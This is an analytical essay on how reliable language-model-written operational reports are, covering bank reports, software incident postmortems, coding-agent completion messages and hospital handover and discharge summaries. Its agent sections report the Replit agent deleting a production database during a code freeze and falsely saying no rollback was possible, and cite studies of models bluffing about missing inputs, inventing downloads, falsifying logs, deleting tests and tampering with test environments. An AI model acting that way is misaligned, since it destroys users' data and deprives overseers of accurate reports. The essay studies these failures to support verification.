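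The researchers also varied the load by sending Qwen2.5-7B one, four or 16 requests at once. At temperature zero its output never changed, and they conclude that banks can process many requests in parallel without causing drift. That conclusion is risky because they tested one small model on their own computer, where no other customers' requests could affect the batch. At temperature 0.2, the scores for questions were 9, 15 and 9 out of 16 as the load rose. These scores show no trend, and they suggest how much results can vary between sets of 16 runs.

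They also claim that repeatable behaviour carries over between a bank's own machines and the cloud, but the study reports no comparison of one model's output in both places. They ran Qwen2.5-7B on their own machine and Granite-3-8B in the cloud, and each model's output was repeatable in its own setting. A bank that plans to move a model should compare its output in both places. Granite is also IBM's own model, so an independent test would be welcome.

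### Harmless rewording and real errors

The main score counts two outputs as identical only if every character matches. This is the right test for a legal disclaimer, but for answers to questions it counts harmless rewording as drift, much as word matching did with the weather forecasts. A low score therefore does not show how often the content changed.

Khatchadourian and Franco also measure factual drift, which ignores wording and compares only citations and numbers. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers at temperature 0.2, factual drift ranged from 0 to 37.5%, while 44% of the outputs failed the exact match, so some of the drift was only rewording. They report factual drift only for this model, so it is unclear whether GPT-OSS-120B's answers differed in facts or only in wording.

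The factual measure can also miss contradictions. If one run reports that losses rose by 8%, another reports that they fell by 8%, and both cite the same annual report, the measure shows no drift because the numbers and citations match. It would also miss the change from office loans to credit cards, which is the kind of difference an examiner would ask about. A comparison of claims, like the one for the WeatherSyn forecasts, could catch both if it covered the direction of each change and its stated cause.

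Numbers count as different only if they are more than 5% apart. The researchers took this tolerance from auditing, where it is a common rule of thumb for which errors are large enough to affect a reader's decisions. Their example of an unacceptable difference is $1.05 million in place of $1.00 million, but that is exactly 5% and so falls within the tolerance.

They apply the same 5% tolerance to the totals from database queries. For the bank with losses of $412 million, any total between $391.4 million and $432.6 million would pass. An auditor may accept a 5% difference in an estimate, such as the future losses on a loan. But a sum of recorded transactions has one right answer, and a database can calculate it to the cent. If a query's total is 3% off, the bank should find the error in the query or the data.

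### Asking for a query instead of a total

Having a model write a database query is called text-to-SQL, after SQL, the language that most business databases use. One request in the IBM study was to sum the amounts for the region "NA" between 1 January and 1 September 2025. A model might write:

```
SELECT SUM(amount)
FROM transactions
WHERE region = 'NA'
  AND date >= '2025-01-01'
  AND date <  '2025-09-01';
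```

The database then finds the matching rows and adds up their amounts. The model never sees the transactions and does no arithmetic.

If the model had instead received all the transactions and replied "$4.81 million", a reviewer who doubted the figure would have to redo the whole sum, and the reply would not explain any difference. The query shows which rows are counted, so a reviewer who knows the database can read it in a minute and notice that the last line leaves out 1 September, because "<" means "before". This is a mistake if the person who made the request meant "between" to include that day. If business is spread evenly over the 244 days, the missing day changes the total by about 0.4%, which is too little for the study's 5% check to catch.

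Queries also make drift easier to judge. On another run, the model might write `date BETWEEN '2025-01-01' AND '2025-09-01'`, which includes 1 September. On a third run, it might put the region after the dates, which changes the text but not the result. Code can tell these cases apart by running the queries and comparing their totals. The test data needs a transaction on 1 September, or the queries with and without that day will give the same total.

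Once someone has approved the query, the bank can save it and run it every quarter without the model, so drift in the model no longer affects the report. If the model writes a new query each quarter, a change in the figures could come from the query rather than from the business.

To reproduce an old figure, an examiner needs the saved query and the data as it was then, because banks correct past transactions. The last digits of a total can also vary if the database uses rounded (floating-point) numbers, as language models do, and splits the sum among several processors. Databases therefore offer exact decimal numbers for money, which give the same total whatever the order of the additions.

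The study's requests were simple, and its consistency scores do not measure whether the queries were right. In a real bank's database, a model may have to choose between columns for gross and net losses, or know that one table counts a loan twice if two branches share it. A mistake in either case can still produce a valid query and a plausible total, so only a reviewer who knows what the columns mean can find it.

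A query can also settle much of the explanation. The bank's code could calculate how much each type of loan added to the rise in losses:

| Type of loan | Change in losses since last quarter |
|---|---|
| Offices | +$31 million |
| Credit cards | +$12 million |
| Other | −$4 million |

If the model receives this table with an instruction to name the largest contributor, it is unlikely to name credit cards, and code can check that the sentence names office loans. The wording may still vary between runs, but the examiner can trace the claim to a line in the table. The table does not explain why office borrowers stopped paying, so if the report gives a reason, such as empty buildings or higher interest rates, the bank needs separate evidence for it.

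### Errors that repeat

Khatchadourian and Franco acknowledge that they measured repeatability, not correctness, which weakens their advice to prefer small models. In the data-to-text tests, the smallest models generally made the most errors, so a bank that chose a model for its consistency alone could get a less accurate one.

For important decisions, they recommend running a model several times and continuing only if the outputs agree. This can catch claims that the data only weakly supports, such as an explanation that changes from run to run. But if the bank's system is fully repeatable, all the runs will agree and the check will find nothing. The bank could instead run the model at a higher temperature while reviewing a draft, to see whether the conclusion changes, and then archive the version it approves.

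Repeatability also lasts only as long as the bank can run the model. A provider may withdraw a version before the examiner arrives, and its replacement may produce a different report from the same prompt. The bank can then rely only on its archive. It can keep the files of an open-weight model, but it also has to keep software and hardware that give the same results. A saved query is less fragile because an examiner can read it and see which transactions it counted, even if the old database no longer runs.

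A repeatable model may also write a different explanation when the input changes in ways that should not matter. Suppose a clerk renames the category "Offices" to "Office property", or exports the table with its rows in a different order. The total losses stay the same, but the prompt has changed, so the model may explain them differently and then repeat the new explanation on every run. Batch-invariant kernels do not prevent this, because they guarantee the same output only for identical input.

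Before relying on a model, a bank could test it on tables from twenty past quarters, making several harmless changes to each table and counting how often the stated cause of the losses changes. It should also make changes that matter, such as swapping the figures for office loans and credit cards, and check that the explanation changes with them. A model that always gives office loans as the cause would be perfectly consistent in the first test, even though its explanation doesn't depend on the figures.

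## Software teams: status markers, incident reports and agents' accounts of their work

Some operational reports consist of a single icon. At Imprint, where the software engineer Will Larson works, engineers post links to pull requests in Slack, a workplace chat program. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that a colleague reviews before it is merged into the main version. After the merge, somebody should add a "merged" icon to the message so others can skip it. People often forgot, so Larson gave the job to a language model.

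The prompt in *Building an internal agent* told the model to fetch the last ten messages, pick out those with exactly one link to a pull request, look up each pull request's status on the code-hosting site GitHub, and add an icon if it was merged or closed. This worked well, except that the model sometimes put the icon on pull requests that were still open, and nobody then looked at them.

A few false icons made all the icons unreliable. Suppose engineers post 100 pull requests a week and the model wrongly marks two of them. Colleagues looking for something to review skip every marked message, so those two changes wait until the engineers who posted them complain. To find them sooner, colleagues would have to open every marked message, which the icon was supposed to make unnecessary. A missing icon does much less harm, because a colleague only opens one message unnecessarily.

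GitHub stores the status as a value that code can copy, so the field-by-field test for shift logs would have given this job to code from the start. Larson replaced the prompt with a script. In simplified form, such a script looks like this:

```
for message in last_messages(channel, 10):
    links = pull_request_links(message)
    if len(links) == 1:
        status = github_status(links[0])
        if status in ("merged", "closed"):
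            add_icon(message, "merged")
```

A script that follows the prompt this closely also copies the prompt's questionable rules. If an author abandons a pull request, it gets a "merged" icon, which is fine for someone looking for reviews to do but would mislead someone checking what is in the product. On a busy day, the eleventh message may never get an icon. But the script makes the same mistakes every time, and anyone who reads it can find them.

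Imprint still starts every new workflow with a prompt, and for many workflows that is enough. If the prompt is too slow or unreliable, the engineers have Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, turn it into a script, which almost always works on the first try. Other engineers review the script before it runs. The script can use the same tools as the model, and can call a model for a single step. For example, if a message contained two links, a script could use a model to identify which one needs a review and still get the status from GitHub.

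Starting with a prompt lets a team find out with little work whether anybody wants the report, and the prompt can later serve as a specification for the script. But the team only moves to code if somebody notices that the prompt is unreliable. At Imprint, engineers whose pull requests were neglected had good reason to notice, and the harm was a late review. At the pump station, a false "AVAILABLE" might go unnoticed until someone starts the pump. If a model can write the script at the first attempt, starting with the script takes little more work than starting with the prompt, so there is little reason to wait for status fields.

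### Drafting incident reports

After an outage, software companies usually write an incident report, or postmortem, which explains what happened, why, whom it affected and what should change. The facts are scattered across several systems and the memories of the people who fixed the fault. *How we optimized LLM use for cost, quality, and safety* (Le, Pieper and McGarvey, 2024) describes how Datadog, which sells monitoring software, built a feature that drafts these reports.

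The feature combines structured data from Datadog's incident software with the Slack discussion among the people handling the incident. The structured data includes alerts, graphs and fields they fill in by hand, such as "Customer Impact". These fields tend to be more accurate than the discussion, which is disorderly, but they go out of date quickly while the discussion stays current. The engineers therefore had to tell the model which information to prioritize.

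Code first collects the data and replaces suspected passwords and other secrets with placeholders, then restores the originals after the model has finished. Each section of the report has its own instructions, and simpler sections go to cheaper models. Writing the sections in parallel cut the time for a draft from over 12 minutes to under one. It also caused repetition, particularly between "What Happened" and "Root Cause", so the engineers added further model calls to remove duplicates and check facts. They spent more than 100 hours on the instructions.

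Datadog asked people who had written earlier postmortems to compare their own reports with drafts for the same incidents on accuracy, conciseness, organisation, coverage and objectivity. The average scores helped the team choose between versions of the template, but they didn't measure how often a draft contained a false statement. The team also tried measuring word overlap, which was as poor a guide to accuracy as it had been for weather forecasts. The team also couldn't be sure that a human report was more accurate than the draft.

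The model's drafts were good at recalling exact events that the logs supported, but people were better at describing the technical systems involved and the steps that would prevent a repeat. Code can list logged events without a model, and the drafts were weaker at the interpretation a company might want a model for. However, the comparison was not quite fair, because the model received no data about Datadog's infrastructure and so had little chance of working out how one service had affected another.

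The model mainly helped by finding relevant facts in the chat, but it sometimes relied on an early message, such as one saying that the incident affected all regions, and overlooked a later one saying that only customers connected to US West had lost data. Datadog's drafts cite the Slack messages behind important statements, but a citation could make this kind of mistake more convincing, because the linked message would support the false claim. Printing the message's time beside the claim would help a little. If the error logs record the region, code could do better by counting the affected customers in each region.

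Le and colleagues found their first version more useful for low- and medium-severity incidents than for the most severe ones. The most severe incidents probably produce the longest discussions, with more claims that someone later corrects.

Datadog used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are long out of date, but engineers have reported similar weaknesses in newer models. daily.dev's *Fixing Claude with Claude* summarises a talk by Alex Palcuie, who works on the reliability of Anthropic's systems. Palcuie found Claude very good at searching logs, but its postmortems were readable but shallow, and missed the real causes. In one incident it mistook a broken cache for a shortage of capacity. A cache saves results so that servers don't have to recalculate them, so when it breaks, the servers can look as if they have too many users. Adding servers might have helped for a while, which would have made the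 wrong explanation more convincing.

### What the writer learns

An accurate draft can also do harm, according to the software engineer Lorin Hochstein. In *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future*, a June 2026 post on the blog Surfing Complexity, Hochstein argues that engineers come to understand a failure by writing about it. An engineer may feel sure of an explanation until they have to write it clearly enough for a colleague to follow. If a model writes the report, no engineer has to do this, and nobody finds out whether the explanation fits the evidence.

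Suppose an online shop's payments fail for 40 minutes, and code assembles this timeline:

| Time (UTC) | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Release log | Version 212 of the payment service released |
| 14:05 | Monitoring | More than 5% of payments failing |
| 14:40 | Release log | Version 211 restored |
| 14:41 | Security log | Expired certificate renewed |
| 14:45 | Monitoring | Failures back to normal |

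A model would quite likely write that version 212 was faulty, because that is the obvious explanation. An engineer who had to explain *how* version 212 made payments fail would look for the faulty line of code. If there was none, the engineer might find that the server's certificate, a file that proves its identity and stops working on a set date, had expired at 14:04. To prevent another failure, the shop would then need a reminder to renew certificates rather than more careful testing of new versions.

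Even if the model named the certificate correctly, the engineer would have learned less about how payments depend on it. The engineer could need that knowledge during the next outage, when nobody has time to read old reports.

Hochstein also thinks generated incident reports are more dangerous than generated code. Code is tested, and if someone misdiagnoses an outage, the outage continues. But a report can include a false connection between two systems, or omit a real one, without anything visibly going wrong. People who use a model to avoid the work of writing a report are also unlikely to check it carefully. And a model that works from logs and chat won't talk to the people involved, who may know things they never typed.

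The argument is persuasive for serious failures, though it rests on experience and general reasoning. Neither Hochstein nor Datadog measured how much engineers learned, and correcting a draft carefully might teach nearly as much as writing one. One could test this by having some engineers write a report and others correct a draft, then asking both groups a month later to diagnose a related fault.

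The argument is weaker for minor incidents. If nobody would otherwise write a report, generating one takes no learning away from anyone and gives colleagues something to search when the fault returns. A report also has many more readers than writers, and readers can learn from an accurate report whoever wrote it. The company therefore has to weigh the benefit to readers against what the writer would have learned by writing it.

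Much of the work is also drudgery. Copying times out of five systems and converting them to one time zone teaches an engineer very little. Hochstein objects to having models write the report, but not to having them gather this material. Code can merge the logs, and a model can search 900 chat messages for the 20 that seem important.

However, choosing those messages involves some interpretation. If the timeline left out the certificate because it seemed routine, the engineer would probably blame version 212 too. Code should therefore include every event from an agreed list of logs, and the model's selection should link to the full discussion. The engineers who handled the incident can then write the causes and next steps themselves. Datadog took a similar view of its own product. It marked the text as a draft, made the generated parts look different from the human ones, and said the author's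 thinking was no less important than the finished document.

### The deleted database at Replit

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running commands and editing files. When it finishes, it usually writes a short message about what it did. That message is also an operational report, because someone uses it to decide what to do next.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from the programming platform Replit. During a code freeze, when the agent was supposed to change nothing, it deleted the production database, which held the app's real data. LatestLY's *Replit AI goes rogue* reproduces Lemkin's posts about the incident. He wrote that the agent had told him a rollback (restoring an earlier version) was impossible because it had destroyed all versions of the database. He later added: "It turns out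 Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

The accounts differ on who recovered the data. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) says that Lemkin did it manually, while an article reposted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. They agree that the data came back, so what the agent said about recovery was false. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* quotes Replit's documentation as saying that a rollback also reverses database changes, which could have raised doubts about the agent's claim. But the same passage refers to the "development environment", so a careful reader might have wondered whether it covered the production data, and could only have been sure by trying the rollback.

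The false report could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, because the deletion was reversible but a user who trusted the report would have given up on the data. A short program that retrieved the list of saved versions from the backup system would have been a much better source.

The agent's confession was not reliable either. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, the agent wrote that it had "destroyed months of work", but Lemkin had been working with it for nine days. It later wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". As aphyr points out in *The Future of Everything is Lies, I Guess*, a model explains its behaviour in the same way that it writes everything else, by producing a likely continuation of the conversation. Such explanations are sometimes right, but an investigator needs the log of the commands that the agent ran to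 find out what happened.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced changes after the incident. The company began to separate development databases from production ones automatically, improved its rollback system and developed a mode in which the agent can only plan. These changes protect the user even if the agent's next report is false.

### How often agents misreport their work

OpenAI has tested what models do when they can't do what a user asks. In one test, it took questions about charts from a benchmark called CharXiv and removed the charts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the share of deceptive responses, meaning those that misrepresented what the model had done or how it had reasoned:

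| Obstacle | o3 | GPT-5 (reasoning version) |
|---|---|---|
| Charts missing | 87% | 9% |
| Web browsing tools broken | 61% | 11% |
| Coding task with an obstacle the model can't overcome | 47% | 17% |

OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-5*, gives the first figure more exactly as 86.7%, the share of cases in which o3 confidently answered questions about images that weren't there.

A report writer can easily create the same situation by accident. If the pump station's log fails to load, the model receives only the instruction to summarise the night and may describe a quiet shift. Code should check that the log has arrived and covers the right hours before it calls the model.

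OpenAI thinks models can learn this behaviour in training. If a grader rewards answers that look successful, it will sometimes reward a model for bluffing. When training GPT-5, the company included impossible tasks and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them. This helped a great deal but didn't solve the problem, as the 17% for coding shows.

These tests were designed to provoke false reports, so ordinary use should produce fewer. In a sample of conversations resembling real use, an automatic monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. Some of the flagged responses were only mildly misleading. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a typical example in Dataconomy's *OpenAI research finds AI models can scheme and deliberately deceive users* (2025). A user asks for a website, and the model falsely replies,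 "Yes, I did a great job."

Other companies' models also fail to report problems. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 agents, including ones based on DeepSeek, GLM and Gemini models, with broken tools and files that didn't exist. All of them gave confident answers without mentioning the problem, often after guessing or switching to another source. When they couldn't download a file, several models wrote one themselves and presented it as the download.

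A manager who states an agent's goal strongly in a prompt to get better work may get a less truthful report. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, by Apollo Research, found that GPT-5 falsified a log in 3.4% of runs when the prompt stated its goal mildly and in 21% when the prompt stated it strongly. Apollo's example of strong wording is "Your only goal is X; nothing else matters".

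The figures for 2026 are mostly much better. Digital Applied (2026) cites a test in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, in which 4.6% of the model's summaries of coding work were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the model was less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had completed a task. But it was less honest under pressure, more often following an operator's instructions to say something false if the lie seemed fairly harmless. It might therefore tell customers that every job is finished, even when that is false, if an operator instructs it to.

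OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, compares several models at their highest reasoning setting. On coding tasks chosen to provoke misleading reports, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra and nearly eight times as often as GPT-6 Sol. When the search tool was unavailable, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to say so ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra and nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol. These ratios show progress, but a team deciding whether to rely on a model's reports needs to know what share of them will be false.

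OpenAI also had GPT-6 Sol redo about 50,000 coding tasks from its own staff. A monitor raised minor flags on 14.8% of them, down from 19.67% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The number of more serious flags fell from 66 to 42. The flags cover all kinds of misbehaviour, including ignored instructions, so only some concern false reports. Deception was among the categories that fell most.

Progress has not been steady, however. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved far more often than GPT-5.5. In about one in 400 real coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as making up research results. Teams should therefore test each new version of an agent.

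Reading a model's reasoning does not always expose a false report. *Why do models task game*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes models whose reasoning contains no plan to deceive. Typically, the model writes only that it will now summarise what it has done, then gives a false summary. It is unclear whether this is intentional in any sense, but a monitor that looks for suspicious reasoning would find little.

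How far a reader can trust an agent's report that a task is "done" also depends on how hard the tasks are. Suppose an agent fails at 10% of its tasks and reports success in 17% of those failures. In 1,000 tasks, it will complete 900 and report them correctly, and it will report 17 of the 100 failures as done. So 17 of its 917 reports of success, or about 2%, will be false. If the agent gets harder work and fails half the time, but still reports success in 17% of its failures, 85 of its 585 reports of success, or about 15%, will be false.

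### Evidence that code collects

Code can record much of what an agent did without asking the agent. Suppose an online shop shows prices in yen with two decimal places, although yen amounts don't have any. A manager asks an agent to correct this everywhere, and the agent replies: "Yen prices now display correctly everywhere, and all tests pass." The program that ran the agent's commands has collected this record:

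```
Last command:    run_tests
Exit code:       0
Tests:           212 passed, 0 failed  (before the task: 214 tests)
Files changed:   invoice.py        +4 lines   -2 lines
                 test_invoice.py   +0 lines  -19 lines
```

An exit code is a number that a program returns when it ends, and zero normally means that it found no errors. The record confirms that all tests passed. It also shows two fewer tests than before, because the agent deleted 19 lines from the test file. The deletion may be legitimate if those tests required the old decimals, but the agent's message would have given the manager no reason to ask about it.

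Each kind of evidence has gaps:

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exit code | Whether a program reported an error | Some test programs return zero even if they find no tests to run |
| Test results | Which checks passed | Faults for which nobody wrote a test |
| File changes | Which lines the agent added or removed | Files that should have changed and didn't |
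| Command log | What the agent ran, and when | Whether it was the right thing to run |

The record is only useful if the agent can't alter it. A separate program should run the tests and write the log, using a copy of the tests that the agent has no permission to change. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* describes an evaluation by the independent group METR in which GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done. Hochstein's assumption that tests will expose bad code therefore holds only if the agent can't interfere with the tests.

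The invented downloads show why one kind of evidence is often not enough. A check that the file exists and isn't empty would pass, because the agent did create a file. A log of network traffic would show that no download took place. If the publisher provides a hash of the file, code can compare it with the hash of the agent's file and detect any substitute.

Such evidence can't establish that the agent did the right task. In the yen example, the agent changed only `invoice.py` and its test file. If the prices in the shop's confirmation emails come from a different file, the emails still show decimals, and "everywhere" is false. The record lists what changed, but code can't check for missed changes unless somebody lists what should have changed. The manager might also have wanted prices rounded up, while the agent rounded to the nearest yen. The tests would pass either way if none of them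 covered rounding.

Someone who understands the request therefore has to spend time comparing it with the result. *Fragments* (Fowler, 2026) reports that the consultancy Thoughtworks concluded from a retreat on the future of software development that verification has replaced writing code as the bottleneck. More evidence will not speed up verification if it arrives as a 4,000-line log. The few lines above are more useful because they put the missing tests where a reviewer will see them.

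The agent's own message is still useful because it can contain information that no log records. If the agent writes "I assumed that emails use the same function as invoices", the reviewer knows what to check. A completion report could therefore start with fields that code fills in, such as the test results and changed files, followed by the agent's account under its own heading. If the agent mentions a test run that isn't in the log, code can flag the contradiction. The agent shouldn't be the one to call the work "done". Code can print "tests passed", and the person who asked for the work can decide whether it is finished.

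## Hospital handover notes and patient summaries

Hospitals have tried using both rules and language models to write the same kind of report. A handover note describes a patient's condition and remaining tasks to the next nurse or doctor. A discharge summary gives this information to the family doctor or clinic that takes over after a hospital stay. Both contain measurements that code can copy, as well as events and opinions that somebody has to interpret.

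Rule-based programs for summarising patient data came before language models. In the late 2000s, computer scientists in Aberdeen, including Ehud Reiter of the SumTime project, worked with clinicians in Edinburgh on BabyTalk, a set of programs that described the condition of babies in neonatal intensive care. Sensors there record heart rate, blood oxygen and temperature every second, and staff enter drugs, equipment settings and treatments. In an earlier experiment, staff were more likely to choose the right treatment after reading an expert's summary of such data than after looking at a graph. But some of those summaries had taken hours to write, so no ward could produce them routinely.

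### From sensor signals to sentences

The first BabyTalk program, BT-45, summarised about 45 minutes of data. Reiter, Gatt and colleagues, in *The Importance of Narrative and Other Lessons from an Evaluation*, describe its four stages:

1. The program looks for patterns in the sensor data, such as spikes and trends.
2. It groups related events. In one case, staff tried to put a line (a thin tube) into a baby's vein at 13:53, 13:58 and 14:08, and took it out each time. The program turned these six entries into one event, a failed insertion.
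3. It chooses which events to report, using rules about their medical importance and the links between them.
4. It puts the chosen events into English sentences.

BT-45 reported three failed attempts "at 13:53" because it always gave the time at which a group of events started. This does little harm here. But if the third attempt had worked, the same rule would have produced "After three attempts, at 13.53 a peripheral venous line was inserted successfully". That sentence would have been false even though its time came from the record, because the line would have gone in at 14:08.

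### Graphs, human summaries and BT-45

The researchers tested whether BT-45's texts helped people make decisions. They gave 35 doctors and nurses 24 cases each: eight as graphs, eight as summaries by clinical experts and eight as summaries by BT-45. For each case, they had three minutes to choose from 18 actions. Experts had already classed each action as appropriate, inappropriate or neutral.

A participant's score was the share of appropriate actions they chose minus the share of inappropriate ones. One case had four appropriate actions and 12 inappropriate ones. Someone who chose two appropriate actions and one inappropriate action would score 2/4 − 1/12, or 0.42.

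The human summaries had the highest average score, 0.39. BT-45's summaries averaged 0.34 and the graphs 0.33, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experts who wrote the human summaries were told not to interpret the data explicitly, so their summaries probably did better because of what they included and how they arranged it.

BT-45 did as well as the experts in cases built around five of the eight main actions, and much worse in the rest:

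| Main action | Human text | BT-45 | What BT-45's texts lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust monitoring equipment | 0.59 | 0.22 | Sensor faults, which its rules ranked as unimportant |
| Manage temperature | 0.55 | 0.33 | A joint description of the baby's two temperature readings |
| Do nothing | 0.61 | 0.43 | An overview of an uneventful period |
| Average of the other five | 0.30 | 0.34 | |

A rule that ignores false sensor readings is sensible when a baby needs treatment, but it hides the problem when a sensor needs adjusting. To choose the right content, the program would first have had to determine what the reader needed to do.

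Leaving out false readings also confused readers. One text reported that blood oxygen "suddenly decreased to 8.1" and, two sentences later, "suddenly decreased to 9.3". The reading had jumped to about 19 in between, but BT-45 correctly treated the jump as a sensor fault and omitted it, so the second fall made no sense. Two discourse analysts who compared the texts concluded that the human ones worked better as narratives, mainly because they linked related events coherently.

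### BT-Nurse on the ward

A later program, BT-Nurse, summarised a whole 12-hour shift from the ward's electronic records. It covered only breathing and circulation, two of the ten body systems in a full summary. Its developers took its medical rules from a consultant and a senior nurse. The program also filled gaps in the record. If nobody had entered when a baby got a breathing tube, it estimated the time from the hourly ventilation readings.

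*BT-Nurse* (Hunter, Freer and colleagues) reports a two-month trial at the Royal Infirmary of Edinburgh. Fifty-four nurses rated 148 summaries for 31 babies in their care, giving 165 sets of ratings.

| The summary was | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 90.3% | 7.9% | 1.8% |
| Accurate | 70.3% | 24.2% | 5.5% |
| Helpful | 58.8% | 33.3% | 7.9% |

The accuracy rating is low for a program that copies and calculates values. The nurses' written remarks help explain why. The researchers split these remarks into 237 comments, 46 of them about incorrect content. Some of the errors came from the patient record, but most were software bugs. For example, BT-Nurse misread a database table, so it sometimes listed problems that staff had already dealt with.

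There were 109 comments about missing content. Many concerned topics the program was never meant to cover, such as nutrition, but others showed the limits of fixed rules for deciding what is important. BT-Nurse never reported the size of a baby's breathing tube, because the size seldom matters. One nurse pointed out that it did matter for a very small baby with a size 2.0 tube.

The trial had no human texts for comparison, because nurses on the ward didn't write detailed handover reports. It also measured opinions rather than effects on patients. But one nurse wrote that the program "picked up the change in HR trend that I had not noticed", which suggests that even a partial summary can include something an experienced nurse has missed.

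BabyTalk's developers did not produce a system for routine use. *Automatic generation of natural language nursing shift summaries in neonatal intensive care* (2012) concludes that doing so would take considerable engineering effort, partly because the hospital had designed its electronic data for people to read on a screen.

### Emergency department handovers

Hospitals later tried language models. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), Hartman, Zhang and colleagues tested a hybrid system that wrote handover notes for patients moving from the emergency department to a ward at a New York hospital. Rules supplied the laboratory results, vital signs, medicines and scan findings. A fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters wrote the medical history, possible diagnoses and immediate care plan.

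The researchers used records from 1,600 patients, mostly for training. Three emergency physicians rated the system's note and the physician's note for each of 50 patients. The system's notes averaged 4.04 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.06 for safety, compared with 4.36 and 4.50 for the physicians' notes. The raters had helped design the rules and correct the training data, and the lead author worked for a company called Abstractive Health. Any bias would probably have favoured the system, so its lower scores are fairly convincing.

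The physicians also rated how dangerous each kind of error could be if nobody corrected the note. In 150 ratings of the system's notes, they never judged an error to be life-threatening. They chose the next most serious level in 13 ratings for missing information, 11 for faulty logic and none for hallucinations. They judged that a hallucination posed a risk in only five ratings, and that risk was mild.

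Llama 2 is an old model, so its scores matter less than its pattern of errors, which later studies also found in stronger models.

### Omissions and fabrications in discharge summaries

Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco had GPT-4 Turbo write the narrative part of the discharge summary for 100 randomly selected hospital stays of three to six days, working from the notes. Twenty-two physicians then reviewed these narratives and the ones doctors had originally written, without knowing which was which. According to *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), the reviewers liked both about equally. They found the model's narratives more concise and coherent but less complete. They also found more errors in them, an average of 2.91 per narrative compared with 1.82 in the doctors' versions.

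*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (2026) compared newer models with physicians on a different task, writing ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning. The table shows the average number of errors per document in both studies.

| | UCSF: GPT-4 Turbo | UCSF: doctors | Poisoning: GPT-5.1 | Poisoning: DeepSeek-V3.2 | Poisoning: doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
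| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 | 1.45 | 1.62 | 0.68 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Fabrications | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

In both studies, the models omitted about twice as much as the doctors but fabricated no more than they did. Omissions are therefore a bigger problem than invented facts, at least in these documents.

Omissions also accounted for most of the errors that could cause permanent harm. The UCSF reviewers scored each error's potential harm from 0 to 7, with 4 meaning that it could be permanent. Six of the model's errors scored 4 or more, and five of those were omissions. The doctors made five errors at that level, all of them omissions. None of the model's fabrications scored that high.

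This doesn't show that a single omission is more dangerous than a single fabrication. The two sets of narratives contained about 261 omissions, ten of them serious, and about 54 fabrications, none of them serious. If fabrications were as likely as omissions to be serious, there would still be about a 12% chance that none of the 54 was serious. Omissions had more total potential for harm mostly because there were so many of them.

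An invented reason can also be harder to spot than an invented event. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a language model summarising simulated family doctors' records wrote that a doctor had raised the dose of a diabetes drug "due to worsening control". The doctor had actually raised it because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and the blood test that would show control was still to come. The dose had been increased, so a reader who checked only the prescription would have found nothing wrong. Language models readily add such links between events, including false ones, whereas BabyTalk's texts often lacked them.

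### Summaries in daily use

The most informative recent trial took place on a 24-bed unit run by Stanford Health Care. From August to October 2025, a system based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro emailed the unit's 11 physicians a draft summary for each patient every morning. The physicians could ignore the drafts, but they used text from them for 219 of 384 discharges (57%).

Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) reports that physicians commented on 100 drafts and found omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They thought 88 could not have caused harm even if left unedited. Eleven might have caused mild harm, though the physicians thought this unlikely in most cases, and one would probably have caused moderate harm.

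In that one case, the draft correctly stated that the patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but omitted that the patient had already completed a nine-day course and that the oral drug was meant to prevent something else. A doctor reading it could have thought the infection still needed treating. Independent reviewers later judged the draft to pose no risk, so even experts disagree about how much an omission matters.

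These figures probably make the drafts look better than they were. Physicians commented on 40% of the drafts they used but only 7% of those they didn't use, and some of the unused drafts may have been worse. They also could only report errors they noticed.

Physicians in the trial believed the drafts saved them more than ten minutes per summary. Computer logs showed savings of three minutes at most, and some physicians took longer than before. The physicians' burnout scores still fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a four-point scale. Correcting a draft may feel easier than writing one from scratch, even when it takes nearly as long. The trial had no control group, so other changes could also have affected the scores.

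A Dutch academic hospital tested a tool in its record system that uses a language model to write discharge summaries. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (2026), eight clinicians compared 292 pairs of summaries without knowing whether a physician or the model had written each one. They rated the model's summaries as equally correct but less complete. Both reviewers of a pair trusted the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%. They rejected nine of the model's summaries.

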